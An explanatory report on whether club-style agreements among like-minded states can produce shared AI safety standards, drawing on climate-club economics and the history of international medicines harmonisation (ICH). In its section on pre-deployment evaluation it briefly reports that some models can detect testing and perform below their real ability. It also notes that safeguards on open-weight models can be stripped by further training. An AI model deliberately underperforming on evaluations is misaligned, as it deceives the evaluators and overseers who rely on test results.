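# Can club-style agreements among like-minded states produce shared AI safety standards?

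## What is a club-style agreement among states?

In a club agreement, a limited group of states follows a shared rule and reserves some benefit for members. States have used such agreements for trade, defence and the safety of products that cross borders. Whether they could also produce common safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer question. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) describes a club as a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something they all enjoy, and gain enough from belonging to pay dues and follow the rules. The dues need not be money. In a trade club, for example, each member contributes by keeping its own tariffs low.

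The government procurement agreement within the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a plain example of a club-style agreement. Governments that sign it open many of their public contracts to one another's companies. The United States Trade Representative's page *WTO Government Procurement Agreement* lists 21 parties, counting the European Union and its 27 member states as one. Companies from countries outside the agreement have no right under it to bid. This makes the right to bid an excludable benefit, which members enjoy and can refuse to outsiders. Any other WTO member can join on terms it settles with the existing signatories, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*.

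Trade specialists call such an agreement plurilateral, meaning that it binds more than two states but far fewer than all. Some plurilateral agreements are not clubs. *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization* (Hoekman, Winters and Ayele, 2021) describes groups of countries that lower trade barriers for everybody, including countries that haven't signed. Those outsiders are free-riding, which means that they benefit without lowering their own barriers in return. The signatories tolerate this because together they already hold most of the market.

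Writers on AI often use "club" more loosely. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* applies the word to the G7 group of rich democracies and to the larger G20, on the grounds that governments that already agree on a lot can set policy faster. Like-minded states share enough values and interests to trust one another's institutions on the issue at hand. The members of these groups fit that description, or at least come closer to it than the world's states as a whole. Such a group is a club in the stricter sense only if its members get a benefit that outsiders don't.

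### The alternatives to a club

A treaty open to all invites every state to accept the same obligations. The standard example of success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In *Why does international regulatory co‑operation matter and what is it?*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, credits the protocol with cutting world consumption of those chemicals by more than 97 percent. A healthier ozone layer protects people whether or not their government signed.

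A bilateral deal has two parties. In 1991, Canada and the United States signed one on air quality that set goals for cutting particular pollutants and committed them to align their regulations in key areas. Two neighbours can tailor such a deal to a problem they share, but it does not limit pollution from a third country.

Members of a club each have some say over its rules, but one power's rules can also spread abroad without any negotiation. Scholars call this the "Brussels Effect" when it happens with European Union law, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that people also speak of a California Effect and a Beijing Effect. For example, the European Union alone decides whether another country protects personal data well enough for Europeans' data to flow there freely. A country that wants the data therefore has a reason to bring its law closer to the EU's, even though it has no vote on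 what EU law contains.

The line between a club and a multilateral agreement is not sharp. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses a classic definition under which three states coordinating on general principles are enough to count as multilateral, while in trade law a multilateral agreement includes everyone. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on a new Chinese-led body, scores the breadth of AI initiatives on a scale from 0 for a club to 1 for universal membership. It gives 0.25 to an American-led network of government AI safety institutes and 1.00 to a Chinese initiative of 2023.

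Which of these forms suits AI is disputed. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that "small cliques" are writing exclusive standards and fragmenting AI governance, and calls for the United Nations to be at the centre. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects a patchwork, with universal bodies for some tasks and narrow coalitions for others, where only a few states have the needed skills or can move quickly enough. It concedes much of the objection, since overlapping bodies leave gaps and a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another. The main disagreement is over whether a forum of all states can agree on anything precise. The United Nations brought its 193 members together on AI in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and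 colleagues, 2026) summarises a later discussion in which some participants saw real progress and others found the talks abstract.

### Sharing a rule, or trusting another state's checks

Harmonisation is one of two main ways for states to make their safety rules work together. It makes the rules of different states the same in substance. States may draft a common text or all adopt one that an international organisation has written. Companies then face a single set of requirements, but states give up some control over domestic law, and a uniform rule may suit one country's conditions badly. The OECD warns against assuming that common rules bring common enforcement. European Union directives apply to every member state, but each state writes them into its own law and enforces them with its own inspectors, so the results can differ a good deal.

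Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own rules but accepts another's test, inspection or certificate in place of its own. The United States and the European Union have done this for inspections of medicine factories since November 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* records that the agency has completed its assessment of the authorities for human medicines in all 27 member states. The European Medicines Agency's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* explains that such agreements let authorities rely on each other's inspections and drop the repeat testing of batches at the border.

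Recognition usually means that a state lets a foreign laboratory certify that a product meets the importing state's own rules. States rarely accept a product because it meets a foreign rule. Even the more limited form saves money. The OECD estimates that its scheme for accepting chemical test data across borders saves more than €309 million a year. But recognition has worked only where the underlying rules were already close and the regulators trusted each other. For AI, the equivalent would be a government accepting another government's test of a model instead of repeating it, which would require some agreement on what the test should look for.

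### Principles, standards and binding rules

International texts on safety differ in how precise and how binding they are. A principle states an aim without saying how to achieve it, as in "developers should release only safe systems". A technical standard specifies which test to run, on which version of the system, and what result counts as a failure. A binding rule requires someone to comply, normally with a penalty if they don't.

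In WTO law, a standard and a binding "technical regulation" can have identical content. According to *Technical Regulations and Standards under the WTO Agreement*, the distinction depends on a single phrase, "with which compliance is mandatory". Whether a rule is binding is therefore separate from how precise it is. A treaty can bind its parties to something too vague to test, and engineers can follow a very exact standard that no law requires. A voluntary standard can also become binding later, when a legislature copies it into law.

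In the context of clubs, an AI safety standard is a written requirement for testing, safeguards, reporting or release that someone can check a developer's conduct against. This definition is broader than the WTO's because it covers both voluntary and compulsory requirements. It excludes statements of principle, even those signed by many governments.

### What an AI safety standard would cover

The most important requirements concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The fullest recent account of how the world handles these models is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a 40-member panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025. The report describes practices that developers have largely devised for themselves.

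Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release, for example whether it could help a novice mount a cyberattack or misuse biotechnology. The panel found that companies currently design most of the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aeronautics, where independent assessment is normal. Good tests are also hard to write, because some models can detect when they are being tested and could perform below their real ability, and a model's training data may have included the answers to a published test. A standard that named one fixed test would soon be out of date, so it would also need a procedure for replacing tests.

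Safeguards are measures that keep a model from assisting with dangerous requests. How well they hold depends on how the developer distributes the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut users off, although the panel judges even this protection insufficient at present. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so other people can remove its safeguards through further training, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. A single safeguard requirement would therefore mean different things for the two kinds of model.

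An incident reporting standard would specify which failures after release a developer must report, to whom and how fast. The European Union will require reports of serious incidents involving AI systems that its law classes as high-risk. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep independent incident databases.

The other parts of a shared standard depend on conditions for release, because a test has little effect if a bad result has no consequences. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, and nobody outside verifies them. Under a shared standard, the same test result would have the same consequence for every company.

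One state's failure on any of these points can hurt people elsewhere. Suppose one country requires thorough testing and a second requires none. If a company in the second country publishes an open-weight model that can assist with cyberattacks, criminals anywhere can download it that day, and the first country's rule does not protect its own citizens. Carnegie's analysts say more generally that borders cannot easily contain access to AI models, even though few countries build the most advanced ones. The harm also does not fall mainly on the careless state. Poorer countries have fewer means of limiting misuse, according to the United Nations panel, and models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

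The benefits of AI safety cross borders in the same way. A state that pays for careful testing also protects neighbours that pay nothing, so each government is tempted to leave the expense to others. A club is meant to counter that temptation by offering benefits it can withhold from non-members.

### Where the power to build frontier models lies

Most states could adopt a perfect standard without changing how anyone builds a frontier model. Only a handful of organisations in the world can assemble the computing power needed to train one. The panel reports that 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 was in the United States, 15 percent was in China, and 10 percent was in all other countries combined.

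These shares set an upper limit on how much of that computing power a club could cover. A club of every country except China would cover 85 percent, a club of every country except the United States would cover 25 percent, and a club without either would cover at most 10 percent. These figures include only clusters known to researchers and are based on where the machines are, which may not be where their users or owners are. The two countries also produce most notable AI models, though the United States has a smaller lead. Institutions in the United States produced 59 such models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, so the two countries accounted for 88 percent.

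Private companies built 91 percent of those models, so firms make most of the decisions about safeguards, access and release. A club of governments could influence those decisions only through national law or with the firms' consent. Many governments are poorly placed to do this because most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

Concentration on this scale strengthens the case for a club, since a small group could in principle cover nearly everything that matters. But the two countries that matter most are strategic rivals, so a club of like-minded states would probably lack one of them.

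### Four tests of success

Governments can found a club, hold summits and publish declarations without changing what any developer does. Four tests show whether a club has produced a working shared standard.

1. The rule is specific. Two competent people who read it and looked at the same developer's conduct would usually agree on whether the developer had complied. "Test models for serious risks" fails. A requirement that names the risks, the point at which testing must happen and the result that blocks release would pass.

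2. Members put it into practice. They write it into law, licences or purchasing conditions, or their developers demonstrably follow it. A signature is not enough, given how far enforcement can vary even inside the European Union.

3. Someone checks. The checker might be a regulator, an independent laboratory or the other members, provided that it can see more than the developer chooses to show and that a bad finding has some consequence.

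4. The rule reaches important outsiders. For AI these are the states and companies outside the club whose models could undo the safety that members have paid for. They may join, copy the rule, or comply because they want something that members control. A club could do well on the first three tests and still fail here, if its members held only a sliver of the world's computing power.

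## Why would a state join a club, and when does it hold?

Economists have measured the temptation to free-ride most carefully for climate change. In a simplified model where countries differ only in size, Nordhaus showed that a country acting alone would set a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide multiplied by its share of world output. A country with a tenth of the world's output would charge a tenth of the efficient price. A world of ten such countries would make 10 percent of the efficient effort, and a world with economies of their actual sizes would make about 12 percent. Free-riding accounts for the shortfall, and no world government can correct it because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it.

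### From swimming pools to treaties

The theory of clubs began with *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), in which the economist James Buchanan asked how many people should share a good such as a swimming pool. The best number is one person or one family for a purely private good, such as a sandwich, and everyone for a purely public good, which nobody can use up. A pool lies between the two. Suppose it costs 100 a year to run and ten families pay 10 each. An eleventh family would cut each family's dues to about 9.09, so the ten should admit it if each of them would pay less than 0.91 to avoid the extra crowding. They should stop admitting families once the added crowding would outweigh the saving in dues.

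A swimming club needs a fence, because few families will pay if anyone can swim for free. Nordhaus argues that a club of states likewise succeeds only if its members can cheaply exclude or penalise outsiders and none of them wants to leave. Crowding is less of a problem for states than for swimmers, because each new member of a trade club brings another market, which usually makes membership more valuable.

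A swimming club can sue a member who doesn't pay, but no court can reliably make a state keep its promises. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore studied treaties that hold only because each party finds it worthwhile to stay. For a club of n members, the condition for staying in is:

value of being one of n members ≥ value of being outside a club of n − 1

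The right-hand side has n − 1 because a state that leaves shrinks the club by one. The club stops growing when no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. A state that leaves still enjoys the cleaner air that the others pay for, and it saves its own share of the cost.

In Nordhaus's version with identical countries and no penalties, only groups of two or three members are stable. Ten countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient one. Larger groups fall apart because each new member adds its own damage to the total the group considers, which raises the group's ideal price and therefore the saving from leaving. The limit depends on the problem. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett showed that full cooperation on some problems is impossible with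 even three countries, while on others it is possible with 200.

### The joining inequality

A small example shows how an excludable benefit changes this. Suppose that complying with a safety rule costs a state 10, and that its own compliance brings it a benefit of 2. Members close their markets to outsiders, and each closed market costs an outsider 2. If m other states are already inside, joining pays when:

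2 + 2m > 10

This is true when m is greater than 4. The inequality omits the safety a state gets from other members' compliance, because the state gets it whether or not it joins. If members left their markets open, the condition would become 2 > 10, so no state would join.

| Other members inside (m) | Gain from joining (2 + 2m) | Cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | Stay out |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | Stay out |
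| 4 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | Join |
| 9 | 20 | 10 | Join |

The same states can therefore settle either all outside the club or all inside it, since none wants to be the only member or the only one left out. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) says trade sanctions have this effect, making every state want to take part if enough others do. Starting the club is the hard part, because five states have to join before a sixth has a reason to.

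Now suppose that one state's market is worth as much as five ordinary ones. Once it joins, every other state would gain 2 + (2 × 5) = 12 from joining, which exceeds the cost of 10, so they all join. Unlike an ordinary state, the large state can therefore enter an empty club and expect the others to follow, and it benefits from their compliance. If it has the same cost of 10 and direct benefit of 2, and ten others follow whose compliance is worth 1 each to it, it gains 12 in all, so it is better off joining first. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has built a theory of global regulation around great powers of this kind.

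The same calculation applies to a member thinking of leaving. Suppose the club consists of the large state and four ordinary ones. If the large state leaves, each remaining member has only three partners. Staying is then worth 2 + (2 × 3) = 8, less than the cost of 10, so the club collapses. If ten ordinary states had joined, each would still have nine partners and the club would survive. A club that starts with one large state can therefore collapse if that state leaves before enough others have joined.

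A state can also join and then cheat. It saves the 10 and keeps its access to the other markets unless it is caught. If members catch cheats with probability p and shut them out, a state does better by complying when 2 + 2mp > 10. With eight other members (m = 8), p has to be above one half. Large benefits therefore don't remove the need for inspection. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance.

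### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus tested this reasoning with data on real economies. His model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, China, India and the European Union, and each region acts only in its own economic interest. Club members commit to a minimum carbon price at home, through a tax, tradable permits or a mixture. They also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders, whatever their carbon content, because its purpose is to make outsiders join. Nordhaus tried all 44 combinations of four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates from 0 to 10 percent.

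Nordhaus estimates whether the United States would gain by joining a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton if all the other rich countries were members. With no tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 percent tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Of the difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other members' tariffs and $36.7 billion from the tariffs the United States would itself charge on countries still outside. That tariff income would disappear if those countries all joined, but the United States would still lose by staying out. Nordhaus estimates that it would lose $10 billion a year as the only outsider to a club with a 2 percent tariff.

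The results for the world depend on how much the club asks of its members.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions taking part, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | All |
| $50 | 2% | No stable club, about 3 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | No stable club, about 4 on average |
| $100 | 10% | Still not all |

The club breaks down at $100 because the cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of exclusion stays the same. In the worked example, if a stricter rule cost 30 instead of 10 and nothing else changed, more than 14 members would have to be in the club already before joining was worthwhile. A higher target can even achieve less than a lower one. At medium tariffs, Nordhaus found that the average global carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target, because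 so many regions preferred to pay the tariff.

Some regions are also harder to recruit than others. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. Regions join most readily if they trade a lot and can cut emissions cheaply. To check the model against history, Nordhaus started it with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and without a tariff. The coalition collapsed in every run.

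This is good evidence that penalties can matter, but only under the model's assumptions that outsiders never retaliate and that governments care only about national income. Nordhaus presents the results as an extended example, not a draft treaty.

### Deep rules or many members

Not everyone accepts that agreements need penalties. By the 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists had noticed that states mostly keep their treaty promises with little threat of punishment. They concluded that technical help, openness and persuasion work better than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states choose what to promise, so they can keep a perfect record by signing treaties that require little.

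They measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. To sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, each must be ready to punish cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments. Even if each country would respond to cheating by never cooperating again, the deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 percent.

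The history of trade fits the idea that more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement fairly well. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the finding against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much more demanding rules in the 1990s, they also made retaliation almost automatic. Arms control fits less well, because the treaties at the end of the Cold War made large cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of that.

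A club may have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. It could gain more from a strict rule than it lost by leaving out the states most likely to break it. Downs and colleagues raise this possibility but say they don't know whether the trade-off is real. Gilligan (2004) argues that it arises when all members must set their policies at the same level, but can disappear when a treaty allows different commitments for different states. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of GATT and the WTO, provides evidence of a trade-off over time. Both bodies increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect faded as more countries joined.

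A shared safety standard is closer to the case that worries Gilligan, since its purpose is for the same test result to have the same consequence everywhere. This favours starting with a few states that have large markets and similar aims. They can write a demanding rule, then admit any state that accepts it as written. Newcomers can't weaken the rule as they join, and each new member gives the remaining states more to lose by staying out.

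A small club should have few members, but they should still carry weight. The Montreal Protocol came into force with 29 states and the European Community, which Gilligan notes together accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals it restricts. The protocol is the usual model of a treaty open to all, but it also penalized outsiders as a club would, by banning trade in these substances with countries that had not joined. Its effect is less certain than its reputation suggests, because most of the early cuts came before ratification, according to Downs and colleagues.

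A state that joins a club by accepting its current rule can still block the next one. *Climate club politics* (Unger, 2026), a review of 136 publications, cites the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, whose members found it harder to agree on objectives as their number rose. A club that plans to expand therefore needs a way to revise its rule without everyone's consent.

### Objections to the model

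Outsiders can retaliate by closing their markets to members, just as members do to them. Suppose they do so in the worked example, and there are ten other states. A state then gains by joining only if more than seven others are inside, compared with more than four without retaliation. Large outsiders would make this worse. Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021), in *Climate clubs: politically feasible and desirable?*, expect that high carbon tariffs would be more likely to provoke retaliation or a legal challenge than to persuade major emitters to join. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation, but that would need the agreement of many of the countries that the tariff would hit.

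The legal difficulty is serious for the same reason. A uniform tariff penalizes a country for how it makes its goods, which Nordhaus concedes appears to conflict with existing treaties. Some later authors look for a way around this. Unger's review includes a 2026 proposal by David Tarr for a club compatible with WTO rules. A club can also avoid tariffs and instead withhold something that trade law doesn't entitle outsiders to, such as technology or shared test results. That is legally easier, but it only works if outsiders want what the club withholds badly enough to join.

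Legitimacy is harder to express as an inequality. Falkner and colleagues interviewed 24 diplomats, officials and researchers in 2020, and 17 of them had not heard of climate clubs. Once they heard the idea, some feared protectionism, some feared a distraction from United Nations talks, and others expected rival clubs to compete for members. Unger gives the example of the European Union and the United States, which negotiated over a common definition of clean steel between 2021 and 2024. If the two had agreed, countries that depend on selling steel to them might have had to follow a definition they had no part in writing.

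Nordhaus can reply that every region in his model is better off under a club with penalties and a modest carbon price than with no penalties. Even regions that stay outside gain more from the members' emissions cuts than they lose to a low tariff. He would also exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rise. These replies address the economic objection reasonably well, but they don't give outsiders a say in the rules, and a government may resent a rule even if its country gains economically.

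The most damaging objection to clubs is their track record in climate policy. Falkner and colleagues distinguish clubs that share an aspiration, clubs that help powerful states bargain, and "transformational" clubs, which have binding rules, benefits for members and sanctions. They found that most real climate clubs demand little and cannot enforce anything. Five years later, Unger found no transformational climate club in operation and none that charges a tariff. The Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2022 has grown to 46 members without charging a tariff. Most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance either burned no coal when they joined or had nearly stopped. Downs and colleagues warned about agreements like this, which require little that members would not have done anyway.

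Defenders of the model can fairly say that Nordhaus predicted weak results from clubs without penalties, and Unger makes a similar point. But this also means that the model's central claim remains untested in climate policy. Nordhaus explains why a club with penalties would hold together once it existed. He does not explain why governments that have avoided penalties for so long would agree to create one, and he admits that there is no clear answer to how such a club would start.

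### Where safety differs from carbon

A club may be easier to start around a safety rule than a carbon price, because much of the rule's benefit can go to the country that adopts it. On average, a country suffers less than a tenth of the damage from its own emissions, whereas a country that tests its medicines properly protects its own patients first. In the worked example, raising a state's benefit from its own compliance from 2 to 9 changes the condition to 9 + 2m > 10, so one other member is enough. At 11, the state would comply without a club, and the club would then serve to make the rules match and spare everyone the expense of repeated tests.

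How much of this applies to AI depends on the type of danger. A government that requires good safeguards protects its people from ordinary failures of the models they use, but protects them much less from misuse of models released abroad.

Outsiders also do a different kind of harm in AI safety than in climate policy. Carbon damage adds up ton by ton, so a club that covers most emissions gets most of the benefit. With some safety risks, a single failure anywhere can hurt everyone. For example, ten states might each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year if they ignore a safety rule, and a 1 percent chance if they follow it. If all ten ignore it, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65 percent. If all ten comply, it is just under 10 percent. If only nine comply, it is about 18 percent. The one outsider nearly doubles the risk compared with full compliance, although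 the club still prevents most of the original danger.

These numbers assume that disasters are accidents and that they occur independently in each state. The risk is greater if the harm comes from a dangerous capability that anyone can copy, as with an open-weight model, because a single release can defeat the precautions of all nine members. Nordhaus's model doesn't cover this kind of risk, since it treats the damage from each extra ton of emissions as constant. He notes only that a catastrophic threshold would raise different design problems and could make membership unstable. When a dangerous capability can be copied, a club could recruit many states and satisfy the joining inequality for every member, but still fail to keep them safe if one capable and reckless developer stayed outside.

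## How did medicines regulators come to share one rulebook?

In April 1990, medicines regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States met in Brussels and founded the International Conference on Harmonisation, renamed the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 2015. Each region supplied one regulator and one association of research-based companies, so the club began with six members. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) traces the idea to the European Community, which harmonised its own members' medicines rules in the 1980s as it built a single market. Plans to bring in Japan and the United States took shape at a World Health Organization (WHO) conference in Paris in 1989.

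The founders wanted to spare companies from having to prove the same thing several times. In its thirtieth-anniversary history, ICH (2021) names stability testing as the most urgent problem of 1990. Manufacturers test stability by storing samples of a drug under controlled conditions and measuring how they deteriorate, then use the results to set its expiry date. The three regions required different studies, so a company selling a drug in all of them had to run several sets. Rules for animal tests differed too. A standard cancer study used at least 500 mice and took two years, so repeating one for another regulator was slow and expensive.

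Each founder already had demanding rules to protect its own patients, so this club did not need a tariff to make anyone adopt them. The companies that would save the most money from matching rules also took part in the negotiations.

### From proposal to national practice

ICH calls its texts guidelines, and any member or observer can propose a topic for one. *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), a staff manual of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the yearly timetable. Proposals are due around early December, a Management Committee ranks them in March, and the Assembly of all members decides in the spring. The organisation that made the proposal usually leads a small group that writes a concept paper, which defines the problem and limits the guideline's scope. The guideline then goes through five steps.

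1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry writes a draft, and each organisation's lead expert signs it. The group's leader can come from industry, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a training page for patients.
2. All members, including the industry associations, approve the draft. The regulators then adopt it separately for public comment.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft at home and collects comments, and the experts revise the text.
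4. The regulators alone adopt the final version.
5. Each regulator brings the guideline into use under its own country's procedures.

The FDA republishes each finished guideline as its own guidance, and ICH's rules allow it to make only minor editorial changes. Larger changes would need new approval from every ICH party. American officials must therefore settle their objections while the experts are still writing, and the manual requires them to clear each draft with the agency's specialists before they sign.

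In the United States, guidance does not bind companies. A company can use another method if it persuades the FDA that the result satisfies the law, though following the guideline is usually safer. Other countries are stricter. The Egyptian Drug Authority's *Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026) makes the same texts binding technical references.

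### The stability guideline, 1993 to 2026

ICH adopted its first stability guideline, Q1A, in 1993. It requires long-term storage at 25°C and 60 percent relative humidity, and a shorter test at 40°C and 75 percent to speed up any deterioration. One set of studies could then support applications in all three regions.

ICH later added supplements, Q1B to Q1F, and a separate guideline for biological products. RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that companies were often unsure which parts applied to biological products. ICH therefore decided to merge everything into a single guideline, Q1, and issued a draft in April 2025. It published the final version on 26 November 2026 with several changes, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*. Regulators can now start implementing it.

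Getting from a public draft to a final text took 19 months, on a subject regulators had agreed about since 1993. An EMA official writing in ICH's history concedes that such timelines don't suit a public health emergency. As the COVID-19 pandemic unfolded, a looser coalition of regulators, without industry members or formal procedures, agreed on some requirements for vaccines and treatments. A club for AI would constantly face the problem of slow timelines, since developers replace their models within months.

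### One file for several regulators

In 2000, ICH agreed on the Common Technical Document, a standard arrangement for the file that a company submits when it wants to sell a medicine. The file has five modules:

| Module | Contents | Same for all ICH regulators? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regional forms and administrative information | No |
| 2 | Summaries and overviews of the evidence | Yes |
| 3 | Chemistry, manufacturing and quality control | Yes |
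| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies | Yes |
| 5 | Studies in patients and volunteers | Yes |

A company can therefore assemble most of its evidence once. An electronic version followed in 2003, and several countries now accept nothing else.

The regulators organize evidence in the same format, but each makes its own decision. The FDA can reject a drug that Japan approves after reading the same studies, without either breaking an agreement. This makes the shared format much easier to accept than mutual recognition of approvals, because each government keeps its right to refuse a product.

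### The 2015 reform and China's admission

The founders ran ICH for its first 25 years, while other regulators mostly watched. ICH created a group for outsiders in 1999 and let them send experts to its drafting groups from 2011. By then companies were testing and making medicines worldwide, and rules written by only three regions no longer covered enough of the industry. In October 2015 the members turned ICH into an association under Swiss law, with an Assembly as its main decision-making body, and invited other regulators to join.

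Applicants to ICH have to accept its existing rules first. SBE News (2025), reporting on Nigeria's admission, lists the three Tier 1 guidelines that a regulator must already have implemented, on stability, the manufacture of active ingredients, and the conduct of clinical trials. A new member must then submit a plan to implement five Tier 2 guidelines within five years, including the Common Technical Document and several rules on reporting side effects. It should implement the remaining guidelines, Tier 3, as soon as possible. Once admitted, it can vote on new guidelines.

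China's regulator joined in June 2017, and the members elected it to the Management Committee a year later. China had often required foreign companies to run separate trials there, which delayed many new drugs for Chinese patients by years. Membership committed the regulator to rules that foreign companies already followed, and gave it a say in future ones. Chinese companies that met those rules at home would also find it easier to sell abroad. The founders gained a very large market that would use the same application file, and none of them had to give up a military or technological advantage.

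Membership has grown quickly since the reform. The latest figures are in *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), a notice from the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic.

| Date | Members | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8 | 2 |
| 2016 | 13 | 22 |
| 2018 | 16 | 28 |
| June 2021 | 18 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 25 | 41 |
| June 2026 | 25 | 43 |

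Not every member is a regulator. Six of the 18 members in 2021 were industry associations.

ICH's growth reduced one benefit of membership for its older members. WHO used to define a "stringent regulatory authority" by its link to ICH, and organisations that buy medicines for poor countries relied on that label. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports that the reform led WHO to reconsider. WHO then restricted the label to regulators with ties to ICH from before October 2015, so later members never received it. The label was one of the few benefits exclusive to ICH members, since anyone can read the guidelines on its website. The label lost its value as a signal once ICH became easier to join, much as Buchanan's swimming pool loses value when it gets crowded.

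### Why inspections took longer

A company can submit a perfect file and still make the medicine in a dirty factory, so regulators also send inspectors. Ten European countries signed a treaty in 1970 to accept one another's factory inspections. European Union law later prevented member states from signing such treaties with new countries on their own. In 1995 the inspectorates therefore set up the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an informal arrangement that more than 50 authorities have since joined. Existing members assess an applicant's inspectorate before admitting it. Members also train inspectors together and use a common manual, but the scheme doesn't oblige them to accept one another's inspections.

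The European Union and the United States tried to go further in 1998 by signing an agreement to rely on each other's factory inspections. It would take effect after a three-year transition, during which each side would decide whether the other's system was equivalent to its own. The transition ended in 2001 without that decision, and the agreement on medicines went largely unused for more than a decade. The FDA had to judge a separate inspectorate in every EU country, and it could learn little from their similar laws about how well each one worked.

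The FDA's workload helped to revive the deal. A growing share of Americans' medicines and their ingredients came from factories in Asia, and every repeat inspection of a good European factory left fewer inspectors for those in Asia. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to rely on foreign inspectorates it judged capable. From 2014 FDA officials observed European inspectorates auditing one another, and EU auditors examined the FDA in turn. The rebuilt agreement took effect in November 2017 with eight EU countries. By July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement was signed, the FDA had accepted the inspectorates of all 28 states that were then EU members.

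Inspectorates in the wider group still cooperate much less. RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort* describes a programme for factories that make active ingredients, in which regulators readily share inspection plans but have made only moderate progress on sharing reports. The number of joint inspections has halved since the previous reporting period. China's regulator now helps write the guidelines that the FDA applies, but the FDA still sends its own inspectors to Chinese factories. It made more unannounced inspections in China and India in its 2026 financial year than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

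### Did industry's seat lower the standard?

The best-known criticism of ICH is *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), by the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed. They argued that regulators and companies had used the language of scientific progress to justify weaker toxicity testing. Harmonisation saved companies money and was supposed to benefit patients by giving them faster access to new drugs, but Abraham and Reed found it highly implausible that patients gained from less safety testing.

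According to ICH's own history, several requirements became lighter. The longest toxicity studies in animals other than rodents fell from 12 months to nine. In cancer studies, companies could now stop raising the dose once an animal's exposure reached 25 times a patient's, even if the animal could tolerate more. They could also replace the two-year study of 500 ordinary mice with a six-month study of genetically modified mice that used less than half as many animals. Some harm appears only after long exposure, so a shorter study can miss it.

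Defenders of ICH answer that a common rule will nearly always be looser than one of the rules it replaces. European law had accepted six-month studies in non-rodents, so nine months was a compromise between that and the longer requirement. They also argue that some tests killed animals without giving regulators useful information. For example, ICH's experts concluded that acute toxicity data from two animal species had no regulatory value. More recently, ICH had better support than an appeal to progress when it proposed dropping two-year rat studies for some drugs, because it had first spent eight or nine years checking whether earlier results could predict the outcome of those studies.

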